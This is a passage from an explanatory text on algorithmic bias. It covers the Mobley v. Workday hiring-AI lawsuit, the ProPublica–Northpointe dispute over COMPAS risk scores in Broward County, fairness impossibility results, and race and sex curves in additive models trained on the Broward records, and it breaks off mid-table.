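The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim together. In July 2025 she included people whom HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, had scored, ranked or screened, although Workday argued that HiredScore used different algorithms.

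In June 2026, Lin ruled mostly against Workday. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that she rejected the company's argument that California's discrimination law does not cover applicants and jobs outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she did so because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. HR Dive reported that one plaintiff can also pursue a claim that the software discriminated against her as someone with asthma and a history of cancer. Lin dismissed a race-based disparate impact claim, but the classes the plaintiffs have since proposed still include race as a ground.

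Workday denies discriminating. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with those the employer asks for, and that it does not train them to use or identify race, age or disability. Even if this is true, the tools could still use proxies such as "Morehouse". The plaintiffs also allege, and Workday disputes, that it trains its software on information about employers' existing workforces, which would carry the same risk as Amazon's later screening system.

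On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse to let the applicants sue as a class and to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that for most of those people there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The lawsuit concerns three features, which Workday says came from two companies, were trained on different data and work only if a customer switches them on, so there may be no single model to inspect even with full access.

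Workday argued that the plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not, whereas one might expect a difference if the software were responsible. But the plaintiffs sued over being turned down, so they would report rejections from both groups of employers even if the features had made older applicants' chances much worse. A more useful comparison would include all applicants and test whether the gap in outcomes between older and younger people is wider at employers that use the features. Nobody can make that comparison because the data don't include applicants' ages.

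As of December 2026, no court has ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. Lin is due to hear both of Workday's requests on March 9, 2027.

### Total effects and single inputs

A matched test can detect a gender effect that is easy to miss in a model's curves. Suppose a tester submits two versions of a résumé to an additive model. One has a woman's name, a women's football team and a women's college, and the other has the male equivalents. The first scores 0.9 lower in log-odds. That difference is the total effect of the three signs of gender, including any weight that a person reading through 50,000 terms would have skipped. The tester doesn't need to see the model, so the test would work equally well on a tool that has no curves.

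The tester can't tell from the total how much each sign changed the score. The college might account for the whole 0.9 drop, or it might lower the score by 1.2 while the team raises it by 0.3. The tester can try all eight combinations of three signs, but thirty signs have more than a billion combinations, and in a black box any of the signs might interact. If the tester knew the model was additive, 31 runs would be enough, one for the original résumé and one for each change. The differences between the original score and the others would be the steps in the model's curves.

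## COMPAS scores compared with later arrests in Broward County

Florida's open-records laws let ProPublica's reporters get the COMPAS scores of thousands of real people and the court files showing what happened to them afterwards. The reporters had no copy of COMPAS that they could test with matched defendants, but outsiders rarely get both scores and outcomes for a hiring tool. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) compared the two in *Machine Bias* and concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, COMPAS's maker, rejected the conclusion and pointed to other figures from the same data. Both sides calculated their figures correctly, and a short formula explains how that is possible.

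### The questionnaire and the score

Northpointe developed COMPAS in 1998. The full questionnaire has 137 items. Staff fill in some from criminal records and ask the defendant the rest, such as whether a parent ever went to prison or whether "a hungry person has a right to steal". No question is about race. Julia Angwin told NPR, in an interview carried by KLCC (2016), that each jurisdiction can use any subset of the questions.

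Most of the 137 items measure needs and have no effect on the risk score, according to the *Official Response to Science Advances* from equivant (Northpointe's newer trading name), which says the risk assessment has only six inputs. The vendor's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes the general recidivism scale as "a linear equation" with 25 items, which is compatible with six inputs if several items feed into one. If the equation is linear, the raw score comes from an additive model whose curves are all straight lines. However, the company keeps the weights secret, and outsiders who have tried to rebuild the score dispute that it is linear.

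The software turns the raw result into a score from 1 to 10 by ranking it against a norm group of past offenders. A 1 means the result falls in the group's lowest tenth, and a 10 means it falls in the highest. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. An 8 is a rank and does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. The same raw result can get a different score if the norm group changes.

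The Broward Sheriff's Office started using COMPAS in May 2008. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg and colleagues, 2010), a Florida State University study, describes interviews of about twenty minutes that staff conducted at the main jail, some at 2:30 or 4 in the morning. The scores had to be ready for the first court appearance, where a judge decides on release. Defendants with a combined score of 8 to 10 were recommended for electronic monitoring, while those at 5 or below had to report in person every other month and phone in weekly.

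Blomberg and colleagues found it difficult to determine how much the scores influenced judges. But *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) cites later work by Cowgill that found an effect at the points where the label changes, such as between scores of 4 and 5.

The argument about Broward concerns COMPAS's general recidivism and violence scales. COMPAS has a separate pretrial scale, which Northpointe built from data on 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan, according to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019).

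### ProPublica's comparison

*Machine Bias* opens with two arrests. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman, had grabbed a child's bicycle and a scooter with a friend, and her record consisted of juvenile misdemeanours. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man, had shoplifted tools and had served five years for armed robbery. COMPAS rated Borden high risk and Prater low risk. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for stealing thousands of dollars' worth of electronics. Any score with modest accuracy will produce pairs like this, including pairs with the races reversed. Age, rather than race, could also explain the difference in ratings, since it was the strongest predictor of a higher score in ProPublica's own analysis.

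ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* provides the systematic evidence. ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial. It matched names and dates of birth to county court records up to 1 April 2016, and a check of 400 cases found errors in 3.75%. A person counted as reoffending if a new criminal offence led to a jail booking within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count.

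For the main comparison, ProPublica dropped people with too little follow-up, which left 7,214, and grouped medium and high scores together as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, higher-risk label | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low-risk label | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, higher-risk label | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low-risk label | 990 | 1,139 |
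| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were 1.7 times as likely as Black defendants to have been labeled low risk.

The gap remained when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, with false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The violence score had a similar gap, 38% against 18%, though it predicted poorly for everybody. Only one in five people labeled higher risk for violence were later charged with a violent crime.

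ProPublica then asked whether differences in criminal history could explain the higher scores. It fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 defendants to predict who got a medium or high score. The inputs were race, sex, age in three bands, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the person later reoffended. The coefficient for Black defendants relative to white defendants was 0.477 in log-odds. ProPublica reported this as Black defendants being 45% more likely to get a higher score. For the violence score, it reported 77%.

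Those percentages apply only when the starting point is the regression's reference case, a white man aged between 25 and 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend. He has a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score, while a Black man who matches him on the other variables has a 25.9% chance, which is 45% higher. This difference comes from a step of 0.477, which multiplies the odds by 1.61. For a man with five prior offences who does reoffend, the same step raises the chance from 62% to 73%, a relative increase of only 17%.

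ProPublica's regression shows that Black defendants tended to score higher than white defendants with a similar basic record, which would happen if COMPAS relied on proxies for race. Angwin and colleagues overstated this result when they wrote that the test "isolated the effect of race". COMPAS has no race input, so the step of 0.477 is only part of ProPublica's regression. It includes the effect of any factor correlated with race that COMPAS uses but the regression omits. Education and employment are likely examples, because Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula includes both. Critics have also faulted how the regression handles age.

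Tim Brennan, one of Northpointe's founders, more or less conceded the point about proxies. He told ProPublica that it is difficult to build a score without items that can be correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness. "If those are omitted from your risk assessment, accuracy goes down," he said. Whether the extra accuracy justifies the higher scores is still an open question, and a regression on race can't answer it.

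### Northpointe's reply

In a 2016 reply, Northpointe's researchers Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan looked at what share of people labeled higher-risk went on to reoffend, whereas ProPublica had looked at how people who did not reoffend had been labeled. Northpointe's measure is called the label's positive predictive value, or PPV. In ProPublica's table, it is 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854).

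On this measure the score was, if anything, slightly lenient toward Black defendants, since 35% of those labeled low-risk reoffended, compared with 29% of white defendants with that label. In The Washington Post (2016), Corbett-Davies, Pierson, Feller and Goel reported that white and Black defendants were about equally likely to reoffend at each of the ten scores. COMPAS also ranked people about equally well within each race. Given two defendants, it scored the riskier one higher 62.5% of the time for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants, by ProPublica's calculation.

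In ProPublica's analysis, COMPAS scores distinguished less sharply among Black defendants than among white defendants. High-risk white defendants reoffended at 3.6 times the rate of low-risk white defendants, while the ratio for Black defendants was 3.0. But the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and ProPublica found no similar difference for the violence score.

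A formula explains the main disagreement. In it, $p$ is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

This follows from counting the labels in a group of $N$ people. Of these, $pN$ reoffend, and a share $1-\text{FNR}$ of those who reoffend have the higher-risk label. For every correct higher-risk label, there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong higher-risk labels by $(1-p)N$, the number of people who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

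*Predicting Crime*, a teaching notebook from Elements of Data Science that repeats ProPublica's analysis, gives base rates of 51.4% for Black defendants and 39.4% for white defendants. The remaining numbers follow from ProPublica's counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| $p/(1-p)$ | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| $1-\text{FNR}$ | 0.720 | 0.523 |
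| Product, the false positive rate | 0.448 | 0.235 |

The small difference in predictive value, which Northpointe emphasised, slightly narrows the gap in false positive rates. Most of the gap comes from the difference in base rates. If the label had a PPV of 61% and a false negative rate of 37% in both groups, as it does for all defendants together, the false positive rates would still be 42% and 26%.

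Closing the gap would mean lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to 23.5%. If their PPV stayed at 63%, this would require the label to miss 62% of the Black defendants who reoffend, instead of 28%. A court could also raise the cut-off for Black defendants alone, but people with the same score would then get different labels because of their race.

Two theorems from 2016 show that this conflict extends beyond COMPAS. Alexandra Chouldechova proved that if two groups have different base rates and a label has the same predictive value in both, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups, unless the label is always right. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores with many levels. If a score is calibrated in each group, the average score of people who reoffend and the average score of people who don't cannot both be equal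 across the groups, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. No formula can avoid these limits, although more accurate predictions can make the gaps smaller.

The theorems show that unequal false positive rates are weak evidence of discrimination inside a tool, but they don't settle whether COMPAS is fair. The rates can change even when the tool treats everyone the same way as before. If police had arrested another 500 Black residents for trivial offences, and all 500 had received low scores and not been arrested again, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have dropped from 44.8% to 35.1%, but the same 805 people would still have been wrongly labelled as higher risk.

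Calibration doesn't guarantee fairness either. A tool that used only race, and gave every Black defendant a 51% risk and every white defendant a 39% risk, would be perfectly calibrated by race on ProPublica's data, but it would be about as discriminatory as a risk score can be. Northpointe's figures therefore rule out only one kind of unfairness, in which the same score means a higher risk for one race than for the other.

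Much of the remaining disagreement is about who has grounds to complain. A judge sees only the label and reasonably wants it to mean the same thing for everyone. A defendant who would not have reoffended is harmed by being wrongly labeled higher risk, and in Broward this happened to Black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Someone can think this disparity is a serious injustice without thinking that the formula caused it.

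### Women and men with the same score

By Northpointe's standard, COMPAS did much better on race than on sex. Blomberg and colleagues tracked people the county released before trial in 2009. The table shows the percentage of them who were arrested again within twelve months.

| Label | White | Black | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18.8 | 18.2 | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium | 38.7 | 38.9 | 42.2 | 19.6 |
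| High | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.1 | 51.3 |

Women labeled medium risk were arrested again about as often as men labeled low risk. Only 765 of the 5,575 people in the study were women, and fewer had a full year of follow-up, so the figure for high-risk women is rough. But the gap also appeared at six months, and ProPublica found it again in the later records, where 47.5% of high-risk women reoffended within two years compared with 61.2% of high-risk men. A judge who read a woman's score of 8 the same way as a man's would overestimate her risk. The gender gap received far less attention than the race figures, even though the county had the evidence six years before *Machine Bias*.

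There are two plausible causes. COMPAS might ignore sex, in which case it would overestimate women's risk because women reoffend less often than men with similar records. Or it might rank people only against others of their own sex, which is the default in the vendor's 2012 guide.

Ranking people within their own sex can change their risk label. For one comparison group of 7,381 people, the guide's cut-offs put a raw score of −0.5 in the fourth decile, which is low risk. If women's raw scores were generally 0.2 lower, their cut-offs would be too, and the same −0.5 would fall in the fifth decile, which is medium risk.

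It isn't certain which comparison group Broward used. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that the county's version had no "unique calibrations for males or females", and ProPublica noted that Northpointe's special test for women was not in use there. But both remarks could refer to a separate product, COMPAS Women, in which case they don't settle the question. ProPublica's regressions give mixed evidence. Women were 19% more likely than men with similar records to get a higher general score, as one would expect from ranking within each sex, but their odds of a higher violence score were only about half those of men.

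The same uncertainty came up in a Wisconsin Supreme Court case. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales, and the trial judge cited the rating, among other reasons, when ruling out probation. Loomis appealed, arguing in part that COMPAS took his sex into account.

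Justice Ann Walsh Bradley's opinion for the court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) records that the parties could not agree on how COMPAS used sex, because the method was secret. Loomis argued that it treated sex as a factor in criminality. The state said that COMPAS assesses men and women identically and then compares each person with others of the same sex. Sex directly affects the score under either account. Extra points for being male would have raised Loomis's score, whereas comparison with other men, who reoffend more often than women, would tend to lower it.

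The court ruled against him. Bradley reasoned that a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women, so using sex makes the score more accurate and benefits defendants too. This is a good argument for treating sex as a risk factor, but it does not fit the state's account of how COMPAS works. Ranking people within their own sex removes the average difference between men and women from the score and will mislead a judge who does not know about the ranking.

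Bradley's ruling also left open whether an accurate generalisation about men can justify a higher risk score, because Loomis had brought only a due process claim, not an equal protection claim. In 1976, despite Oklahoma's statistics on young men and drinking, the US Supreme Court relied on equal protection to strike down a state law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21.

Wisconsin courts may still consider COMPAS scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The presentence report must include warnings for the judge that the weights are secret and that some researchers have questioned whether the score disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. It must also state that the score describes groups rather than individuals, that Wisconsin had not validated it on its own population, and that Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.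 The required warnings don't mention that the same score can mean a different risk for a man and a woman.

### Errors in the Broward records

Three years after *Machine Bias*, Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, found a mistake in the file that ProPublica and most later researchers had used. The court records ended on 1 April 2016, so only people who had a COMPAS assessment by 1 April 2014 could be followed for a full two years. ProPublica applied that limit to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. Someone assessed in October 2014, for example, stayed in the file only if they reoffended. The file therefore included 998 reoffenders who should have been excluded, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

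| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds. The false positive rate depends only on people who did not reoffend, and the mistake did not affect them. The false negative rate barely changed because the 998 extra people had almost the same mix of scores as the other reoffenders.

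The correction weakens Northpointe's figures more. Of all defendants labeled higher risk, 48% did not reoffend, compared with 39% in the published data. Among white defendants with that label, slightly more than half did not reoffend. The gap in predictive value between the races also widens, from four percentage points to six. Northpointe had used ProPublica's file for its reply and did not notice the problem either. Any model trained on the uncorrected file to predict reoffending will also learn a base rate that is too high.

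Barenstein left some other oddities in the data uncorrected. For example, ProPublica dropped the last 756 people on its list without explanation, and the data include strangely few assessments from June and July 2013.

A correction of this sort can't fix the label itself, because the records show new charges rather than new crimes. Elements of Data Science points out that a charge depends on witnesses and prosecutors as well as the police, and race could affect what each of them does.

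A difference in detection could be enough to reverse the conclusion about calibration. Suppose that 60% of released defendants of each race committed another crime within two years, and that 72% of the Black offenders but 50% of the white offenders were charged. The recorded reoffending rates would be 43% and 30%, the same as Barenstein's corrected figures. A score calibrated to those records would overstate the risk of Black defendants relative to white defendants, because Black defendants would reoffend less often than white defendants with the same score. The real difference in detection may be much smaller, but it can't be measured from the Broward records, which contain only offences that led to a charge.

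Missed court dates are largely free of this problem. COMPAS also scores the risk of missing court, but ProPublica did not analyse that score. Blomberg and colleagues did, and found that 62% of defendants missed a hearing within a year, although COMPAS had rated 74% of the whole sample low risk for this. Their data did not show whether the missed hearing was for the case that led to the score or for an older one.

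The scores may also have influenced the outcomes that researchers used to check them. A high score in Broward brought a recommendation for electronic monitoring, which could have deterred some people from committing crimes and made it easier to catch others. A comparison of scores with later arrests includes both effects, and nobody has separated them from the risk that COMPAS was meant to predict.

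## Race and sex curves in models trained on the Broward records

To study how a model uses race as an input, researchers have trained their own additive models on the Broward records and drawn the curves. ProPublica's comparison can't show this, because it measures how often COMPAS was wrong about Black and white defendants. The additive models are outcome models, which predict whether a defendant had a new arrest within two years rather than the COMPAS score. The curves come mainly from two training methods, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which uses small decision trees, and the neural additive model (NAM), which uses neural networks.

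### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

The program first divides each numerical input into bins, such as narrow ranges of age. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) describes this step in detail. All the curves start at zero, so the first prediction comes only from the model's constant. About 45% of the people in ProPublica's file reoffended, so the model starts by giving everybody a 45% chance of reoffending.

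The program then takes one input, say race, and calculates each person's error, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. Since 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, the errors average about +0.06 and −0.06. The program fits a small decision tree that predicts the error from race alone, but adds only a fraction of the tree's output to the race curve. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (2018) found that 1% worked well. At that rate, the step for Black defendants rises by 0.0006 in log-odds, and the step for white defendants falls by the same amount.

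Next the program updates the predictions and moves to another input, such as age, where it uses a tree to sort defendants into at most three age ranges. After the last input it returns to race. It can repeat this cycle up to 5,000 times, but stops early if its predictions for cases held back from training are no longer improving.

The training steps are tiny so that an input doesn't get all the credit for a pattern just because it came first. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) explains that the order of the inputs then doesn't matter. Suppose Black defendants had more prior arrests on average. As the curve for prior arrests rises, part of the +0.06 error disappears, and the race trees have less left to correct. If training continues until the curves stop changing, the errors average zero within each racial group. The gap between the groups on the race curve is then the difference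 in reoffending that the other curves don't account for. With race as the only input, the gap would be 0.49, the difference between the log-odds of 51.4% and 39.4%.

Each tree uses a single input, so the program can add up all the trees for that input to get one curve, which it then centres. It repeats this on different random subsamples of the records and averages the results. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, say this averaging makes the model more stable. For the best results, Nori and colleagues recommend 100 subsamples, 5,000 rounds and 100 trees at each step. That is up to 50 million trees per curve, though the finished curve still has only one number per bin.

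### How a neural additive model learns its curves

A NAM has a separate neural network for each input. The network for age, for example, takes in an age and outputs one number, the contribution of that age. The model then adds up the outputs of all the networks. For the Broward records, Agarwal and colleagues used networks with three layers of 64, 64 and 32 units.

Training starts from random weights. The program takes a batch of up to 1,024 defendants, compares the predictions with what happened, and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight in every network would reduce the error. It then adjusts all the weights together and moves to the next batch. The networks for race and prior arrests therefore adjust to the same errors at the same time, whereas an EBM updates one input at a time. To draw a curve after training, the researchers feed a network each possible value of its input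 and plot the outputs.

Some training settings can change the race curve. A penalty on large contributions tends to keep a curve near zero unless moving it improves the predictions enough. Feature dropout switches off whole networks at random during training, at a rate of 5% in this experiment. While the network for prior arrests is off, the race network learns some of the pattern that the two inputs share. The race curve can therefore include part of an effect that would appear in the prior-arrests curve of another model.

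Liyanage and Thayasivam showed that an EBM's settings can greatly affect how important sex looks in its curves. Their model predicted people's incomes, and they looked for settings that kept it accurate while narrowing the gap between the shares of men and women it classed as high earners. The average size of the contribution from sex fell from 0.44 to 0.14, while the AUC stayed at about 0.93.

Two NAMs trained on the same records can differ because they start from different random weights. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained 100 of them on the Broward records and drew all 100 curves for each input as thin, semi-transparent blue lines. The lines merge into a dark band where the models give similar results and spread out where they differ. The pink shading behind the lines is darker where the data include more defendants.

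A curve can be wrong even when the band around it is narrow. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data from known curves, refitted EBMs on 250 resamples and used the spread to draw intervals around the models' predictions. The intervals should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but did so only 29% of the time with five inputs and 51% with twenty. Their new training method reached about 95%, with intervals roughly five to seven times as wide.

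These tests used EBMs and numerical outcomes, and Fang and colleagues leave yes-or-no outcomes such as rearrest to future work. The problem could be larger or smaller for the NAM. But refitting a model can't reveal an error that all the refitted versions share, so 100 overlapping lines are weaker evidence than they look.

### The race curve

Agarwal and colleagues began with a single NAM design for all defendants. They divided the records into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on each part. The AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender, averaged 0.737, with a standard deviation of 0.010 across the five tests.

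Agarwal and colleagues plot a curve for every input but discuss only the curves for race and the degree of the charge. The race curve is higher for Black defendants than for white or Asian defendants. The researchers conclude that both the model and the data may be racially biased, and they propose setting the race curve to zero after training.

If the model was trained on ProPublica's file as released, its data included 998 reoffenders who should have been excluded. Removing them would lower the model's constant but probably wouldn't remove the racial gap. With Barenstein's corrected reoffending rates of 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, the gap in log-odds before adjusting for other inputs grows from 0.49 to about 0.57.

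Agarwal and colleagues also say that the NAM is as accurate as black-box models on these records, but the table they cite has no results for Broward. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) supports the claim. It tested several models on 6,167 of the Broward defendants, using nine inputs. The table gives the share of people for whom each model's yes-or-no prediction was right.

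| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| NAM | 68.2% |
| EBM | 68.3% |
| EBM with pairs of inputs | 68.4% |
| XGBoost, a black-box ensemble of trees | 66.4% |

Always predicting "no new arrest" would be right about 55% of the time. XGBoost's last place doesn't mean much, because it ran with the same settings on every dataset and careful tuning might have helped it. Still, combining inputs freely brought no gain. The same study also tried a model that can give an input different curves for different subgroups. On the Broward records, this model used about five extra curves and was right 67.8% of the time.

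Additive models also come close to less interpretable models in accuracy on many datasets besides Broward's. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and judged the loss of accuracy from choosing an additive model to be modest in many applications. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a 20-dataset benchmark in which seven kinds of additive model were competitive with five black boxes. Accuracy is therefore a weak reason to use a model that nobody can interpret for defendants like those in Broward.

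Equal accuracy doesn't show that the effect of race is the same for everyone. Women are about a fifth of the defendants, so a model could get the race gap wrong for them with little change in its overall accuracy.

### Separate curves for men and women

Agarwal and colleagues next treated predictions for men and women as separate tasks in one model. Each input has several small networks instead of one. The men's and women's curves for race are both weighted sums of the same race networks' outputs, but each sex has its own weights. The weights can differ where the patterns for men and women differ, but where the patterns are similar, the weights can be too, and the women's curve benefits from the much larger amount of data on men. A reader still sees only one curve per input for each sex.

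| AUC | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of curves | 0.716 ± 0.026 | 0.735 ± 0.009 | 0.737 ± 0.010 |
| Separate curves | 0.723 ± 0.019 | 0.737 ± 0.009 | 0.739 ± 0.010 |

The gains are much smaller than the variation between test sets, so they are weak evidence that men and women need different curves. The men's race curve looked like the original one, as expected given that 81% of the people in the data were men. The women's race curve was lower than the men's for Black defendants and higher for white and Hispanic defendants. Charge degree (felony or misdemeanour) was almost twice as important for women as for men. The remaining curves were similar for both sexes.

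Agarwal and colleagues describe the race result as a lower risk for Black women, and a higher risk for white and Hispanic women, than for their male counterparts. That wording is easy to misread because each curve shows a contribution relative to an average, and the overall difference between men and women is in the constants. Suppose the constant is −0.10 for men and −0.70 for women, and the step for white defendants is −0.12 for men and −0.02 for women. If all other contributions are zero, a white man has a predicted risk of 44.5% and a white woman 32.7%, even though her step is higher. It is safer to conclude that changing the defendant's race from white to Black raises the prediction less for women than for men.

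Even the difference between the racial gaps for women and men might be due to chance. ProPublica's file has 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. If 19% of each group were women, there would be about 700 Black women and 470 white women. With a reoffending rate of around 35% among women, sampling error alone could make the two gaps differ by up to about 0.27 in log-odds, using the usual 95% margin. That is more than half the unadjusted racial gap of 0.49. Agarwal and colleagues show the curves only as plots and do not test whether the men's and women's gaps differ.

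There is even less evidence on Hispanic women. The file includes 1,064 people who were neither Black nor white, and if the same share were women, that group would include about 200 women across several ethnic groups.

### What could produce the race curve

The race curve is direct evidence that the NAM gives a Black defendant a higher risk than a white defendant who matches on every other input. We can't infer from it that COMPAS does the same, because COMPAS has no race input and so no race curve. Labelling a plot of the NAM's curve "COMPAS" can easily mislead readers about this.

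Biased labels could have produced the race gap, but so could missing inputs, a real difference in reoffending or, for the smaller groups, chance. The curve therefore doesn't establish Agarwal and colleagues' tentative suggestion that the records are biased. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that such plots can't explain why a model learned what it did.

If police were more likely to catch Black offenders, the biased labels would raise the race curve's step for Black defendants. Inputs can also be biased, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives prior arrests as an example of a risk factor that racial profiling influences. A bias that affects both the labels and the inputs can disappear from the race curve.

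In a hypothetical town, everybody committed four offences in the past two years and will commit four more in the next two. The police make arrests for half of group A's offences and a quarter of group B's, so people in group A have two prior arrests and will have two new ones, while people in group B have one of each. A model that predicts new arrests from prior arrests fits these records perfectly with no contribution from race. It still rates group A as twice the risk of group B, although both groups behave identically. A flat race curve would therefore not have shown that the Broward records were free of racial bias.

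A better test of biased labels would compare outcomes that depend on the police to different degrees. If the race gap were large for drug possession, which police often discover through stops and searches, and small for crimes that victims report, unequal detection would be the likely cause, but victims can be prejudiced too. Missed court dates would be another useful comparison, though someone may miss a hearing just because they had no way of getting there.

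Race can also stand in for inputs that the model lacks, such as income, housing or neighbourhood. Retraining the model with them would show whether the race gap shrinks, but the result could be hard to interpret. If adding neighbourhood removed the gap, the reason might be that poor neighbourhoods make reoffending more likely, or that police patrol them more heavily.

The gap might also reflect a real difference in how often Black and white defendants with similar records commit new crimes. Checking this would require a measure of offending that doesn't rely on arrests, such as confidential surveys, which people may not answer honestly. This explanation overlaps with the one about missing inputs. If unemployment, for example, caused the difference in behaviour, a model that included unemployment could attribute the difference to it instead of to race.

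Chance is the easiest explanation to check. For Black and white defendants, the 95% margin on the unadjusted gap of 0.49 is about ±0.10, so the groups' recorded reoffending rates do differ. For a group of 30 people, the margin on its step would be about ±0.7, so chance could hide or produce almost any plausible effect. The position on the race curve of a small group, such as Asian defendants, should carry little weight without an interval around it.

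In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) followed 8,690 Broward defendants from their first release and compared Black and white defendants in the same COMPAS risk group. The percentages below come from their counts and are not adjusted for how long each person was at liberty.

| COMPAS group | Black defendants with a new arrest | White defendants with a new arrest |
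|---|---|---|
| Low | 22.6% (492 of 2,179) | 17.3% (409 of 2,362) |
| Medium | 35.6% (547 of 1,538) | 31.5% (252 of 799) |
| High | 39.8% (563 of 1,416) | 37.1% (147 of 396) |

Han and colleagues tested for racial differences with a method that accounts for time at liberty. The difference in the low-risk group was far too large to be due to chance. It remained when they compared people with the same score on the 1-to-10 scale, and when they adjusted for other demographic details and the charge. After that adjustment, Black defendants in the low-risk group were arrested at 1.25 times the rate of white defendants, with a 95% interval from 1.09 to 1.43. The differences in the medium and high groups were not statistically significant, but those groups were smaller, so the test may have missed real differences.

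Given these results, chance is unlikely to explain the race gap among low-risk defendants, and the recorded characteristics don't account for it. The results don't distinguish between biased labels and missing inputs as causes. Han and colleagues suggest unequal access to housing, jobs and social services after release as a plausible cause, but they also mention differences in enforcement. They assume that race has no direct effect on when someone reoffends once circumstances and the score are taken into account, so their analysis can't test this.

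The difference took about nine months to become statistically detectable. Slow-acting causes such as unemployment could explain this delay, but so could heavier policing from the first day, since it would also take time to produce enough arrests for the difference to show.

If the gap is concentrated among low-risk defendants, a single race curve misrepresents it. Without terms for pairs of inputs, the model would learn an average gap, too small for people with short records and too large for people with long ones.

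The results also suggest that a positive race step and the complaint against COMPAS are different problems. Judged by recorded arrests, COMPAS slightly underestimated the risk of Black defendants labeled low-risk relative to white defendants with the same label. Adding race as an input could raise Black defendants' scores and make the predictions fit the records better. But the model would then use race directly, and if the difference came from policing, the higher scores would penalize Black defendants for being watched more closely.

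## Why equally accurate additive models draw different race curves

Agarwal and colleagues drew their race curve with a single training method. Chang and colleagues fitted additive models to the Broward records in nine ways. Among the models that predicted about equally well, race affected the predicted risk in some but not in others. Someone who saw only one of the plots could have become confident that race raises the predicted risk or that it doesn't, depending on the plot.

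### The Broward comparison

Chang and colleagues predicted reoffending for 6,172 defendants from six inputs. They trained each model on 70% of the records, tuned it on 15% and tested it on the remaining 15%. They did this five times with different splits. The table covers the four methods whose race curves they discuss.

| Method | How it learns a curve | AUC | Race curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | Small trees, with the inputs taking turns | 0.743 ± 0.014 | Clear effect |
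| EBM-BF ("best first") | Small trees, always on the most useful input | 0.745 ± 0.017 | Flat or nearly flat |
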